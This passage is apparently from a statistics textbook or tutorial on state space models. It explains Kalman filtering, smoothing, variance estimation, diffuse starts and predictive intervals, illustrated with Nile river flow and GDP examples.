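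Part of the covariance depends only on where the regressor's scale starts, because the level of 104.5 is the expected value at x = 0. If x is usually about 3, the analyst can instead report the expected value at x = 3, 120.6 (standard error 2.23), and the effect of x being one unit higher than usual, 5.4 (standard error 0.44). These two estimates are easier to explain, and the covariance row shrinks from −3.00 to 0.41, while the forecast and its variance stay the same.

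Readers often want to know why a forecast has changed. The rise from 115 to 126 has three sources. The slope was already expected to add 2, the rise in x from 3 to 4 adds 5 at the old coefficient, and the remaining 4 comes from last period's forecast error, which raised the level (adding 2), the slope (0.5) and the coefficient (1.5). Showing these revisions separately keeps readers from mistaking a revised estimate for a change in the series itself.

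These standard errors cover only part of the uncertainty about a component. Proietti (2008), in *Structural Time Series Models for Business Cycle Analysis*, distinguishes precision, which is how closely the data determine the component as the model defines it, from validity, which is whether that definition matches what the reader has in mind. For example, a level can have a small standard error and still contain the effect of a regressor that the analyst left out.

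### Similar forecasts, different components

The division of an error depends on the variances, which the data may not determine well. In the worked example, suppose a second analyst is more certain of the level, with a variance of 2 instead of 4, and less certain of the coefficient, with a variance of 0.472 instead of 0.25. Both analysts forecast 115 with a variance of 10, and both attribute 1.875 of the error to noise.

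| | Original variances | Second analyst's variances |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the error given to the level | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Part given to the regression effect | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Next forecast | 126.0 | 126.3 |

The forecasts differ by only 0.3, but one analyst would report that the underlying level had risen more than expected, and the other that the regressor mattered more. If x is always close to 3, their forecasts will stay similar. A large change in x would help to separate the two explanations. At x = 6, the forecast variance is 16.75 with the original variances and 22.75 with the second analyst's.

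Sometimes no amount of data can determine the division among the components. The local level model assumes that the irregular is independent of the level disturbances. Morley, Nelson and Zivot (2003), in *Why Are the Beveridge-Nelson and Unobserved-Components Decompositions of GDP So Different?*, examine what happens without such an assumption. The 2001 draft shows that, for a random walk plus noise, the data determine the variance of the level disturbance, but only the sum of the irregular's variance and its covariance with the level disturbance in the same period.

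For the Nile, that sum is 15,099, which is the variance of the irregular if the covariance is zero. If the correlation can take any value, the irregular's variance can be anywhere from about 11,070, when the correlation is 1, to 20,600, when it is −1. All these models give the same forecasts, forecast variances and filtered levels, but the standard error of the filtered level depends on the correlation. Once the gain has settled, this standard error is the familiar 63 if the correlation is assumed to be zero, but it could be anything from 0 to 98 without that assumption.

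Morley and colleagues' main example is quarterly US gross domestic product (GDP) from 1947 to 1998. They divide the logarithm of GDP into a random-walk trend and a cycle, which is a temporary departure from the trend.

| | Trend and cycle disturbances uncorrelated | Correlation estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the cycle | 7.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Standard deviation of the quarterly trend disturbance | 0.69% | 1.24% |
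| Correlation | 0 (imposed) | −0.91 |
| Log-likelihood | −286.6 | −284.7 |

GDP has a smooth trend with long, large swings around it when the disturbances are assumed to be uncorrelated, but when the correlation is estimated, most quarterly movement is in the trend and the cycle is small and brief. An economist would draw opposite conclusions from the two models about whether recessions do lasting damage. The test against zero correlation has a p-value of 0.048, which is only just significant at the 5 per cent level. The difference in log-likelihood is equivalent to reducing the standard deviation of the forecast errors by about 1 per cent.

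According to *Trend-Cycle Decomposition*, which uses the same GDP data, the estimated correlation could arise because trend disturbances also affect the cycle or because cycle disturbances also affect the trend, and the unrestricted model cannot distinguish the two. Iwata and Li (2011), in *Why Are Trend Cycle Decompositions of Alternative Models So Different?*, make the general point that anyone who extracts two components from one series has to impose restrictions that define them.

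Plots of filtered components do not help to check such restrictions. At each step, the filter changes every component by a multiple of the same forecast error, so these changes are perfectly correlated when the gain is constant. Morley and colleagues emphasise that this happens even if the model assumes that the true disturbances are independent.

Outside information about a variance can narrow the choice. Statistical offices publish standard errors with their survey estimates. Tam (2026) puts these into the observation equation for ten years of monthly Australian employment figures in *Bayesian Seasonal Adjustment for Survey Time Series*. The estimated variance of the seasonal disturbance then falls to zero, which means that the seasonal pattern is fixed and its apparent changes were survey error. Tam's comparison model has no irregular component, so any noise in the data had to go into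 the level or the seasonal component. This makes the contrast sharper than it would be with an ordinary structural model.

### Smoothing: revising the division with later data

Later observations also help to show how an earlier forecast error should be divided among the components. Suppose the next observation in the worked example is 121, 5 below its forecast of 126. The previous error of +5 now looks less like a lasting change. With the disturbance variances from the reporting table, the division of that earlier error changes as follows.

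| Part of the error of 5 | Estimated at the time | Estimated one period later |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| Regression effect | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Irregular | 1.88 | 3.48 |

Smoothing makes this revision for every period, working backward from the end of the series with the stored output of the filter. In the local level model, the rule for each year is:

smoothed level = filtered level + J × (next year's smoothed level − next year's predicted level),

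where J is the variance of the filtered level divided by P_{t+1}. If later data have moved next year's level away from its prediction, this year's level moves a fraction J of the way too. For the Nile, J settles at 0.733. The filtered level for 1969 was 819.6, which was also the prediction for 1970. The smoothed level for 1970 is 798.4, or 21.3 lower, so the smoothed level for 1969 is 819.6 − 0.733 × 21.3 = 804.0.

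For a longer state, software usually works with a running sum of later forecast errors, r_t:

r_{t−1} = Z_t′v_t/F_t + L_t′r_t,

where L_t = T(I − K_tZ_t) and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The smoothed state is a_t + P_t r_{t−1}. After the last observation there are no later errors, so the sum starts at r_n = 0, and the smoothed state in the final period equals the filtered one.

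The last six years of the Nile series show the effect.

| Year | Flow | Filtered level | Standard error | Smoothed level | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 912 | 964 | 63 | 887 | 49 |
| 1966 | 746 | 906 | 63 | 860 | 50 |
| 1967 | 919 | 909 | 63 | 843 | 51 |
| 1968 | 718 | 858 | 63 | 818 | 53 |
| 1969 | 714 | 820 | 63 | 804 | 57 |
| 1970 | 740 | 798 | 63 | 798 | 63 |

The low flows of 1966 and 1968 to 1970 lowered the estimated level for 1965 by 76. The two estimates for 1970 agree only because there are no later data yet, and new data are likely to change the estimate for 1970 more than that for any earlier year.

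The weights on each year's flow, which Proietti gives for a long series, explain why. For the Nile, the smoothed level far from the ends has a weight of 0.154 on the same year's flow, 0.113 on each neighbouring year's and 0.083 on those of the years next to them. At the end of the series there are no later years, so the weight is 0.267 on the same year's flow and 0.196 on the previous year's. Each new observation takes over some of this weight. In *Computing Observation Weights for Signal Extraction and Filtering*, Harvey and Koopman (2000) show how to calculate such weights in any linear state space model, including those with changing regressors.

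Smoothed estimates for neighbouring years also share most of their errors, which affects the standard error of any change between them. In the middle of the Nile series, each smoothed level has a standard error of 48. The difference between two successive levels has a standard error of 35, whereas treating them as independent would give 68. To calculate the correct figure, the analyst needs either the covariance between the two years' estimates or a set of simulated paths for the whole series, which also lets the analyst calculate any other change directly.

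### How large the revisions are

Orphanides and van Norden (2001) show in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* that, for given model variances, the variance of a revision is the variance of the filtered estimate minus the variance of the smoothed estimate. For a recent Nile level this is 4,032 − 2,327 = 1,705, a standard deviation of 41. About 46 per cent of the revision variance comes from the first additional year of data and 85 per cent from the first three, so the estimate of a given year's level is nearly final after about three years.

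Estimates of economic components can take longer to settle and be revised by more. Orphanides and van Norden studied the output gap, the percentage by which an economy's output is above or below its trend, which central banks use when setting interest rates. For American data from the 1960s to 1997, they compared the estimates that eight methods would have given at the time with the estimates from data published in 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gaps. For five of the eight methods, the original estimate had the opposite sign to the later one more than 40 per cent of the time.

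They also separated three causes of the revisions: corrections to the published output figures, new estimates of the model's parameters, and hindsight from later quarters. Data corrections were usually the smaller part. In a structural model with a drifting slope, most of the revision came from hindsight, and its size was consistent with the model's standard errors. In two models with a fixed long-run growth rate, new parameter estimates played a large part, and the revisions were significantly larger than the standard errors implied. American growth had slowed during the period, so re-estimation repeatedly lowered the growth rate that these models hold fixed.

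*The information content of real-time output gap estimates*, a study of the euro area, found that models using only output, or output and inflation, were rather uninformative in real time. Adding business-cycle indicators and measures of labour and capital improved the estimates substantially. Revisions do not mean that the method is faulty. Proietti calls them a natural consequence of using each new observation well.

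### Which estimate to use

Forecasting requires the filtered state at the end of the series, moved forward with T. Smoothed components are better for explaining the past, for example in a chart of how much of each year's road deaths came from the trend and how much from petrol prices. They have the smallest standard errors and, unlike filtered components, do not lag behind turning points. The last few values on such a chart need wider bands than the rest, or a note that they will change. Smoothed disturbances help locate outliers and breaks.

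To judge past forecasts, the analyst should use the forecast errors v_t and their variances F_t, not the smoothed estimates. These errors still contain some hindsight if the analyst estimated the model's variances from the whole series. Orphanides and van Norden remove it in their test of real-time performance by re-estimating the parameters at each date from the data available then.

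## Estimating the variances and starting the filter

The Kalman filter takes the variances as given, so an analyst usually estimates them by running the filter many times with different values and keeping the ones that make the observed series most probable. The filter also needs a distribution for the state before the first observation, but a random-walk level has no natural one.

### The likelihood from forecast errors

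The probability density of a whole series is the density of the first observation, times the density of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The filter supplies every factor, because y_t given the past is normal, with the one-step forecast as its mean and F_t as its variance. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log L = constant − ½ Σ (log F_t + v_t²/F_t).

Proietti and Luati (2012), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of time series models*, call this the prediction error decomposition. The term v_t²/F_t penalises errors that are large relative to their forecast variance, and log F_t penalises keeping that term small by giving every forecast a large variance. The Nile forecast for 1873 was off by 177.9 and had a variance of 24,468, so v_t²/F_t was 1.29. Halving the variance would lower log F_t by 0.69 but raise v_t²/F_t by 1.29, so the smaller variance fits that year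 worse.

One of the variances needs no search. Since the forecasts of the local level model depend only on q, the analyst can run the filter with σ²_ε = 1 and σ²_ξ = q, call the resulting forecast variances F*_t, and calculate the best irregular variance directly:

σ̂²_ε = Σ (v_t²/F*_t)/(n − 1).

Only q remains to be found. The table gives the results for the hundred Nile flows.

| q | Settled gain | Estimated σ²_ε | Estimated σ²_ξ | Settled forecast variance | Log-likelihood |
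|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed level) | 0 | 28,638 | 0 | 28,638 | −650.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 19,490 | 195 | 21,540 | −635.2 |
| 0.097 | 0.27 | 15,099 | 1,469 | 20,600 | −632.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 8,520 | 8,520 | 22,300 | −636.2 |
| unlimited (no noise) | 1 | 0 | 27,998 | 27,998 | −647.3 |

The best q is approximately the one with the smallest one-step forecast variance. At q = 0.01 the level adjusts too slowly to the drop in flow around 1899, and at q = 1 it follows the noise in individual years. The data are about 15 times as probable at the best q as at q = 0.01, and about 37 times as probable as at q = 1.

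The usual 95 per cent interval for the ratio q, where the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum, runs from about 0.014 to about 0.55. A century of data therefore leaves q uncertain by a factor of about 40, and the settled gain could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.52.

Standard errors describe the uncertainty in an estimated variance badly. Pelagatti (2011), in *State Space Methods in Ox/SsfPack*, reports a level variance of 1,469 with a standard error of 1,271. The ordinary 95 per cent interval would run from −1,023 to 3,961, although a variance can't be negative. The same calculation on the logarithm of the variance gives an interval of 270 to 8,000 for the variance, which is closer to what the likelihood implies.

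### Searching for the maximum

With more than one ratio to estimate, the analyst needs a numerical search. A quasi-Newton routine starts from a guess, calculates the slope of the log-likelihood there, takes a step uphill, and uses the change in slope to choose the next step. It stops when further steps no longer raise the log-likelihood. Pelagatti searches over the logarithms of the variances to keep the variances positive, and starts from round guesses of 1,000 for the level variance and 10,000 for the irregular variance.

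The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm smooths the series using the current variances, then replaces each variance with the average over time of the squared disturbance estimate plus that estimate's error variance. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. No round can lower the likelihood, but progress is slow close to the maximum and slowest when a variance is near zero. Analysts sometimes run EM first and finish with a quasi-Newton routine.

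### Starting a random-walk level

A damped slope can start from its long-run distribution. The variance of that distribution grows without limit as φ approaches 1, so a random walk, where φ equals 1, has no long-run distribution to start from. Proietti and Luati describe two ways to start a random walk. The analyst can treat the starting level as a fixed unknown number, or use a diffuse start, which gives the starting level a normal distribution and lets its variance κ go to infinity.

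The simplest way to program a diffuse start is to set κ to a large number. Koopman and colleagues use a preset constant in their program. However, a preset κ can be too small for the data. With a starting mean of zero and κ = 1,000,000, the first gain for the Nile is 0.985, so the forecast for 1872 is 1,103 instead of 1,120. If the analyst enters the flows in cubic metres, the irregular variance is about 1.5 × 10²⁰ and a κ of one million is negligible, which fixes the starting level almost exactly at zero.

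Computers normally keep about 16 significant digits, so a κ that is too large causes rounding errors. At κ = 10²², adding the irregular variance of 15,099 leaves κ unchanged, so the computed gain is exactly 1 and the computed variance of the filtered level is 0 instead of 15,099. The next gain is then 0.09 instead of 0.52. In models with several diffuse elements, rounding can produce negative variances.

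Exact methods let κ go to infinity algebraically, before the computer does any arithmetic. Koopman's version, published in 1997, splits the starting variance into an ordinary part and a part multiplied by κ:

P_1 = P_* + κP_∞.

The filter carries the two parts separately until the data have removed the second, which takes one observation for a local level and two for a local linear trend. With the trend, the forecast of the third observation is then 2y_2 − y_1, which lies on the straight line through the first two, and the forecast error has variance 6σ²_ε + 2σ²_ξ + σ²_ζ.

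Piet de Jong's 1991 method treats the unknown starting values as regression coefficients. The analyst runs the filter from a starting level of zero. Each forecast error is then a known number minus a known multiple of the true starting level, so a weighted regression of those numbers on the multiples estimates that level. According to SAS's *The UCMs as State Space Models*, part of the manual for its structural model procedure, both methods give the same final output.

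### Which errors the likelihood leaves out

Under a diffuse start, the first forecast error v_1 depends on an arbitrary starting mean, and F_1 is unbounded, so the term −½ log F_1 would send the log-likelihood to minus infinity whatever the variances were. The diffuse likelihood therefore drops the first error, which is why the Nile log-likelihoods above have 99 terms. This loses no information about the variances, because the first flow only locates the level. Shephard (1993), in *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1) and a Local Level Model*, shows that the diffuse likelihood is the likelihood of the 99 year-to-year changes.

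A model with d diffuse elements loses d prediction errors from the likelihood. Fixed regression coefficients count as diffuse elements because the filter starts each one with unlimited variance. The filter's final value for each coefficient is its generalised least squares estimate, which comes from ordinary regression with weights that account for the dependence between observations. The numerical search then only has to estimate the variances, even in a model with ten regressors.

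The d errors to drop need not be the first d in the series. In a local level model of the British drivers with the seat belt law as its only regressor, d is 2, and the errors to drop are the first, for January 1969, and the 170th, for February 1983. The law's variable is zero until February 1983, so the earlier data carry no information about its coefficient. A program that always drops the first two errors loses a useful one for February 1969 and keeps the 170th, which has an infinite variance.

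In SAS's formula, each dropped error still contributes a term −½ log F_∞, where F_∞ is the part of the forecast variance that κ multiplies. This term normally depends on the regressors and not on the variances, so it doesn't affect the estimates. It does change with the regressor's units, so the units affect AIC comparisons. SAS gives an exception for models that include past values of the series as regressors. In those models the term depends on the parameters, and dropping it can change the estimates.

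Treating the starting level as a fixed unknown gives a different likelihood and somewhat different variances. *Stochastic level model*, a page of an online time series course, reports a level variance of 1,218 and an irregular variance of 15,337 for the Nile with this approach, so the settled gain is 0.24 instead of 0.27. Choosing between the two likelihoods is like choosing whether to divide a sum of squares by n or n − 1. Proietti and Luati recommend the diffuse likelihood when the series is short and the level moves little compared with the noise.

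### Variances estimated at exactly zero

An estimated variance is often exactly zero, as the level variance was in the Finnish smooth trend model. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a help page for the program RATS, explains that the likelihood can keep rising as the variance falls to zero and would rise further if the variance could be negative. The search then stops at zero. Econometricians call this the pile-up problem because the estimates pile up at zero in repeated samples.

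For the local level model, a simple statistic, L, shows when the estimate of q is zero. We subtract the average from the series and, for each date, add up the deviations so far. L is the sum of the squares of these running totals, divided by n² times the variance of the series. It is large when the series spends long spells on one side of its average. In a long series, the diffuse likelihood rises as q increases from zero only if L exceeds 1/6, which is also the average value of L when the level is constant. The distribution of L is skewed, with a few very large values, so about two-thirds of constant-level series fall below the average and get an estimate of zero. For the Nile series, L is 2.50, so an estimate of zero was unlikely.

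An estimate of zero is correct when the level is constant, but it is a problem when the variance is small and positive. Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component in the Local Level Model*, found that the frequency of zeros depends crucially on how the analyst starts the filter. The top row of the table gives their figures for a constant level. The other rows come from *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, in which Stock and Watson (1998) simulated 5,000 series for each case. The results depend on the product n√q, and a given value of this product implies a different q for each length of series.

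| n√q | True q with 100 observations | True q with 34 observations | Zeros, starting level estimated | Zeros, diffuse start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.022 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.087 | 30% | 13% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 7% | 2% |

Suppose a series has a true q of 0.1, about the same as the Nile's. With a diffuse start, the estimate is zero one time in a hundred when there are 100 observations, and about a quarter of the time when there are 20. The table also strongly supports using the diffuse start, which cuts the number of false zeros by roughly half or more.

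Statisticians were slow to accept that the estimates were exactly zero. Shephard recounts that Craig Ansley and Paul Newbold simulated 10,000 series of 50 observations from a moving average with θ = −0.9, which corresponds to a settled gain of 0.1. In 3,278 of the series, the estimate of θ lay between −0.99 and −1. Ansley and Newbold argued that no estimate could equal −1 exactly, but later work proved that it could.

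### What a false zero does to a forecast

If the level variance is wrongly estimated as zero, the forecast is the plain average of all past observations and responds less and less to new data. For a series of 100 observations with a true q of 0.01 and an irregular variance of 1, the correct filter forecasts the next value with an error variance of 1.11, while treating the level as constant gives 1.35. The error variance calculated from the constant-level model would average about 1.18 both one and 20 periods ahead, although the true error variance of its forecasts rises to 1.54 at 20 periods. The errors are smaller for series that actually produce a zero estimate, because their levels have usually wandered less than most.

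Whether a zero is false can be hard to tell. Pelagatti added a single permanent drop in the late 1890s to the Nile model. The estimated drop was 248, the log-likelihood rose by 10, and the level variance fell to 0.00000002. The two models give these forecasts:

| | Moving level | Fixed level with one drop |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 1971 | 798 | 850 |
| Standard deviation, 1971 | 144 | 128 |
| Standard deviation, 2000 | 251 | 128 |

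The improvement in fit strongly favours including the drop. It doesn't show that the level was otherwise constant, because with 100 observations we would often estimate the level's variance as zero even if the level moved by 5 or 6 units a year. The fixed-level model also rules out a second drop, which is a strong assumption when the river has just had one.

A false zero for a slope costs more at long horizons, and one for a coefficient keeps an outdated effect in the forecast.

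### The median-unbiased estimator

Stock and Watson's remedy replaces the maximum of the likelihood with an estimate that is too high half the time and too low half the time. It has three steps:

1. Calculate a statistic that tests whether the level is constant, such as L.
2. Find by simulation the median of that statistic for each possible value of n√q.
3. Take the value of n√q whose median equals the statistic from the data.

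Stock and Watson publish the medians in a lookup table. An L of 0.266 gives n√q = 5, and any L below 0.118 gives zero. Maximum likelihood gives zero for L up to about 0.167, so the new estimator returns zero less often. When the true n√q is 5, it returns zero in 24 per cent of series, compared with 35 per cent for the diffuse likelihood.

The estimator's drawback is a longer tail of estimates that are much too high. By Stock and Watson's measure of efficiency, it does about as well as diffuse maximum likelihood for n√q up to about 8 and clearly worse above 10. It isn't needed for the Nile data, where the level plainly moves and maximum likelihood is the better choice. There, an L of 2.50 gives a q of 0.047, half the maximum likelihood estimate.

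Their main example is the trend growth rate of American output per person, in quarterly data from 1947 to 1995. They model each quarter's growth as a trend rate that follows a random walk, plus noise that lasts several quarters. Economists widely believed that growth had slowed after about 1970.

| Estimation method | Standard deviation of the quarterly change in the trend rate | Trend growth, 1950s | Trend growth, 1990–95 |
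|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, starting rate estimated | 0 | 1.80% | 1.80% |
| Maximum likelihood, diffuse start | 0.04 | 1.91% | 1.68% |
| Median-unbiased, from L | 0.13 | 2.25% | 1.36% |

In the first row, trend growth is constant. An economist who used that row in 1995 would have forecast income per person in 2005 about 4 per cent higher than one who used the last row. The data don't show which row is right. None of the six tests Stock and Watson tried rejects a constant trend even at the 10 per cent level, the six median-unbiased estimates range from 0 to 0.13, and the 90 per cent interval based on L runs from 0 to 0.62. The last row uses the largest of the six estimates, so it shows how much slowdown an estimate of zero could miss, but it is weaker evidence that the slowdown happened.

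Tom Doan, in *Stock and Watson JASA 1998 (Median Unbiased Estimator)*, a forum post, says that 5,000 simulations leave considerable error in the lookup table and offers one based on more simulations. The table is also valid only for the model used to build it. Buncic (2021), in *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate of interest*, argues that Laubach and Williams, in their influential model of that rate, applied the method to a misspecified intermediate model, where it can't recover the ratio they wanted. That ratio controls how steeply one component of the estimated natural rate trends downward.

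Ito, Noda and Wada (2017), in *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, propose another solution, which estimates all the time-varying coefficients in one large weighted regression. For given variances, the result equals the Kalman smoother's. They don't choose the variances by maximising the likelihood, and they report that false zeros become negligible.

### Priors and simulation

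A Bayesian analyst gives each variance a prior. As in the simulation for selecting regressors, each round starts by drawing a path for the state. The computer then calculates the disturbances along that path and uses them to draw new variances. After many rounds, the draws show the range of plausible variances. Forecasts that average over these draws don't depend on a single estimate, which is the best reason to use the method on a short series.

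The usual prior, the inverse gamma, is convenient but has a bias of its own, because it acts like extra disturbances added to the data. It prevents false estimates of zero, but it also rules out zero when the true variance is zero. With the Nile's 100 annual observations, a prior worth one disturbance of 100 units would keep the estimated level variance above roughly 100²/100 = 100, a standard deviation of 10 a year, even if the level were constant.

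Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner (2010), in *Stochastic model specification search for Gaussian and partial non-Gaussian state space models*, avoid this by rewriting the level as

μ_t = μ_1 + ωz_t,

where z_t is a random walk that starts at zero and has disturbances of variance 1. The number ω is then the standard deviation of the level disturbance, with either sign, and it enters the model like a regression coefficient. A normal prior centred on zero gives small variances as much room as the data want. The sign of ω has no meaning, since changing the signs of both ω and z_t leaves the level the same, but it is useful in a plot. If the level moves, the draws of ω form two humps on either side of zero. If it doesn't, they form one hump at zero.

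They also borrow the spike-and-slab idea from regressor selection, which gives ω some probability of being exactly zero. The model then estimates the probability that the level, slope or coefficient varies, and the forecast averages over both possibilities. For a series like American growth, where zero and 0.13 are both reasonable, this reflects the uncertainty better than choosing either number. The result depends on the prior, especially in short series, so the analyst should repeat the forecast with a tighter and a wider prior.

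### Discount factors

In their textbook *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models*, Mike West and Jeff Harrison avoid estimating the disturbance variances. When the filter moves to the next period, they divide the variance of the filtered state by a discount factor δ slightly below 1, instead of adding σ²_ξ. With δ = 0.95, the variance grows by about 5 per cent in each move.

In the local level model, the gain then settles at 1 − δ. The Nile's gain of 0.267 corresponds to a δ of 0.733, and a δ of 0.95 corresponds to a q of 0.0026. The forecaster picks δ from experience or by comparing the likelihoods of a few values. A single δ can set the drift of a whole group of coefficients, each in proportion to its own uncertainty, whereas the standard model needs a separate variance for each. This suits forecasters who run hundreds of series or have to update in real time. Choosing δ also avoids variance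 estimates that pile up at zero.

The drawback is that the implied disturbance variance depends on the variance of the filter's current estimate, which has little to do with how fast the level moves. If a regressor stays at zero for 50 periods, dividing the variance of its coefficient by 0.95 each period multiplies that variance by 13, although the effect has not changed. For the same reason, West and Harrison hold the disturbance variance constant when they forecast several periods ahead.

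### Fitting to errors several steps ahead

The likelihood uses one-step errors, but a forecaster may care only about next year's total. An alternative is to choose parameters that minimise in-sample errors h steps ahead. *smooth in python* (Svetunkov, 2026) describes software with several such criteria for exponential smoothing models. Some use only the error at horizon h, and others combine the errors at all horizons up to h. Svetunkov reports that these criteria shrink the smoothing weights towards zero, more strongly for longer horizons and less for longer series.

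If the local level model is right, fitting the variances to multi-step forecast errors has no advantage over fitting them to one-step errors. The gain affects an h-step error only through the error in the current level, so the same gain is best at every horizon. One-step errors give the most precise estimate of that gain because h-step errors overlap. The argument for multi-step fitting is that real series depart from the model. For example, if the level partly returns to its old value after each move, the best gain is lower for long forecasts than for short ones, and fitting to multi-step errors will produce that lower gain.

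The pull towards zero is a drawback if false zeros are already a concern. Svetunkov warns that the estimates are noticeably biased in small samples and prefers, for such samples, a criterion that sums the logarithms of the mean squared errors at each horizon, so that the longest horizon doesn't dominate. The new software makes an existing option easier to use but doesn't change the case for maximum likelihood as the default.

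### Scaling, starting points and short series

Search routines work best when the parameters have similar sizes, so it helps to divide the series by the standard deviation of its changes before fitting and then convert the results back. Pelagatti also divides the log-likelihood by the number of observations. A search over logarithms cannot reach a variance of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so it stops at some tiny number, such as the 0.00000002 in the Nile model with a drop. The analyst should set such a variance to zero, refit, and check that the log-likelihood is the same. A search over standard deviations can reach zero exactly, but it must not start there, because the slope of the likelihood with respect to a standard deviation is always zero at that point.

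For a local level model, the correlation between successive changes gives a quick starting value for q. Norway's correlation of −0.38 implies a q of 0.63, which is some way from the final estimate of 1.44 but close enough to start the search. Shephard found more than one local maximum in at most 2.5 per cent of his simulated local level series, and in about 1 per cent of those with 50 observations, so one starting point is usually enough. Models with more variances need several starts, as the Finnish series showed, and each variance should be the largest in at least one of them. When Pelagatti fitted a model with a trend, a cycle and a seasonal component to Italian industrial production, the estimation stopped with a warning that the likelihood was nearly flat around the maximum. His estimates looked reasonable, but different variances would have fitted almost as well.

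With fewer than about 40 observations, the data are seldom enough to estimate more than two variances. The analyst can fix the others at zero for a stated reason, take variance ratios from longer series of the same kind, or use a prior. When a variance is estimated as zero, a useful check is to raise it until the log-likelihood has dropped by about 1, then forecast again with the new value. If the two forecasts lead to the same decision, the zero estimate is harmless.

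## Building and reading the one-step-ahead interval

Once the analyst has estimated the variances, the Kalman filter gives a forecast of the next observation, Z_t a_t, and the variance of its error, F_t. With normal disturbances, the 95 per cent predictive interval is

Z_t a_t ± 1.96√F_t.

For other probabilities, only the multiplier changes, for example to 1.64 for 90 per cent or 0.67 for 50 per cent. For the Nile in 1971, the forecast is 798 and F_t has settled at 20,600, which gives a standard deviation of 143.5. The 95 per cent interval is therefore 798 ± 281, or 517 to 1,080.

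### The parts of the forecast variance

Uncertainty about the Nile's level in 1970 contributes 4,032 to the forecast variance, the level's random move from 1970 to 1971 contributes 1,469, and the irregular contributes 15,099. Nearly three-quarters of the variance is therefore noise in a single year's flow, which a better estimate of the level would not reduce. A forecaster who knew the 1970 level exactly would still need an interval of ±252.

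A regressor adds uncertainty about its coefficient, multiplied by the regressor's value. For a level and one regressor,

F_t = P_μμ + 2x_tP_μβ + x_t²P_ββ + σ²_ε,

where P_μμ and P_ββ are the variances of the level and the coefficient in P_t, and P_μβ is their covariance. In the earlier worked example, where the regressor was 4 and the forecast 126, F_t was 9.35, so the interval is 126 ± 6.0. The table shows what happens to the same forecast at other values of the regressor.

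| x | Forecast | Uncertainty about the state | Irregular | F_t | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 115.3 | 4.78 | 3.75 | 8.53 | ±5.7 |
| 4 | 126.0 | 5.60 | 3.75 | 9.35 | ±6.0 |
| 8 | 147.5 | 11.90 | 3.75 | 15.65 | ±7.8 |
| 12 | 169.0 | 24.40 | 3.75 | 28.15 | ±10.4 |

The interval is narrowest when x is about 1.9, not when it is zero, because errors in the level and the coefficient partly cancel there. With a random-walk level and a fixed coefficient, the formula becomes simpler once the gain has settled:

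F_t = F* + (x_t − x̄_t)²V_β.

Here F* is the forecast variance if the coefficient were known, V_β is the variance of the estimated coefficient, and x̄_t is an exponentially weighted average of the regressor's past values, with the same weights the filter gives to past observations. A regressor value is therefore unusual if it is far from recent values. If the regressor stays close to its recent average, the level has already absorbed most of any error in the coefficient.

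For the British drivers, the petrol coefficient has a standard error of 0.098, and the one-month forecast variance is about 0.0052. A petrol price 10 per cent above its recent average adds only about 0.0001 to the variance. A price twice the recent average adds 0.0046, which makes the interval 37 per cent wider. Even the wider interval assumes that drivers respond to a doubling in the same proportion as to the smaller changes in the data.

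### An interval for the observation or for the level

The filter's other variance, P_t, gives an interval for the state. Commandeur and colleagues write the 90 per cent version as a_t ± 1.64√P_t. For the Nile's level in 1971, P_t is 5,501 and the 95 per cent interval is 798 ± 145, about half as wide as the interval for the flow. If used for the flow, this interval would contain the next observation only about 69 per cent of the time.

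In a local level model, the interval for the level is easy to confuse with the interval for the next observation, because the predicted level and the forecast are the same number. For each date, the program that Koopman and colleagues document returns the predicted state with its variances in P_t, and the forecast with its variance F_t. For the Nile, the two intervals therefore differ only in the variance used. Zivot plots 50 per cent bands of ±0.6745 standard errors. With his standard error for the level, 74.17, the band for 1971 is ±50 and would contain the flow about 27 per cent of the time. A 50 per cent band for the flow is ±97.

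The default plot in Scott's R package shows a third kind of band, the distribution of the level plus regression effects given the whole series. This band is narrower than a forecast interval because it leaves out the irregular and uses later data. To get a band for future observations, the analyst has to use the package's prediction function. The analyst can quickly check a 95 per cent band from any model against ±1.96σ_ε, which is ±241 for the Nile, because a band for observations can't be narrower than that.

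### What the probability means

If the model is right and its variances are known, the next observation has a 95 per cent chance of falling inside the interval, given the data so far. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes this prediction interval from a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed but unknown number, such as a constant regression coefficient. A future flow is random, so its forecast would need an interval even if every parameter were known exactly. Some textbooks and programs call both kinds "confidence intervals", which adds to the confusion between levels and observations.

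Values near the center of the interval are more likely than values near its limits. The 1971 flow has a 50% chance of falling between 702 and 895, in the middle third of the interval. A flow just outside the limits is only slightly less likely than one just inside, so a planner shouldn't treat the upper limit as a maximum.

The interval's stated probability applies to one observation at a time. Chatfield points out that when a forecaster gives a separate 95 per cent interval for each month of the coming year, the chance that at least one observation falls outside its interval is much greater than 5 per cent. For one-step intervals issued month by month, the forecast errors are independent if the model is right, so the chance of at least one miss in twelve months is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent.

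### Large errors and missing data

F_t depends on the variances, the regressor values and which observations are missing, but not on the size of recent errors. From 1899 to 1902, the Nile's flow was below its forecast by 359, 197, 111 and 261. The root mean square of those errors is 249, well above the model's standard deviation of 143.5, but the interval for 1903 is still ±281. The errors have lowered the centre of the interval by about 250 since 1899 without changing its width.

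This is reasonable if the variances are constant, because a few large errors are then due to chance and don't help predict the next one. It is a poor assumption for series with calm and turbulent periods, such as share prices, where a large error is often followed by more.

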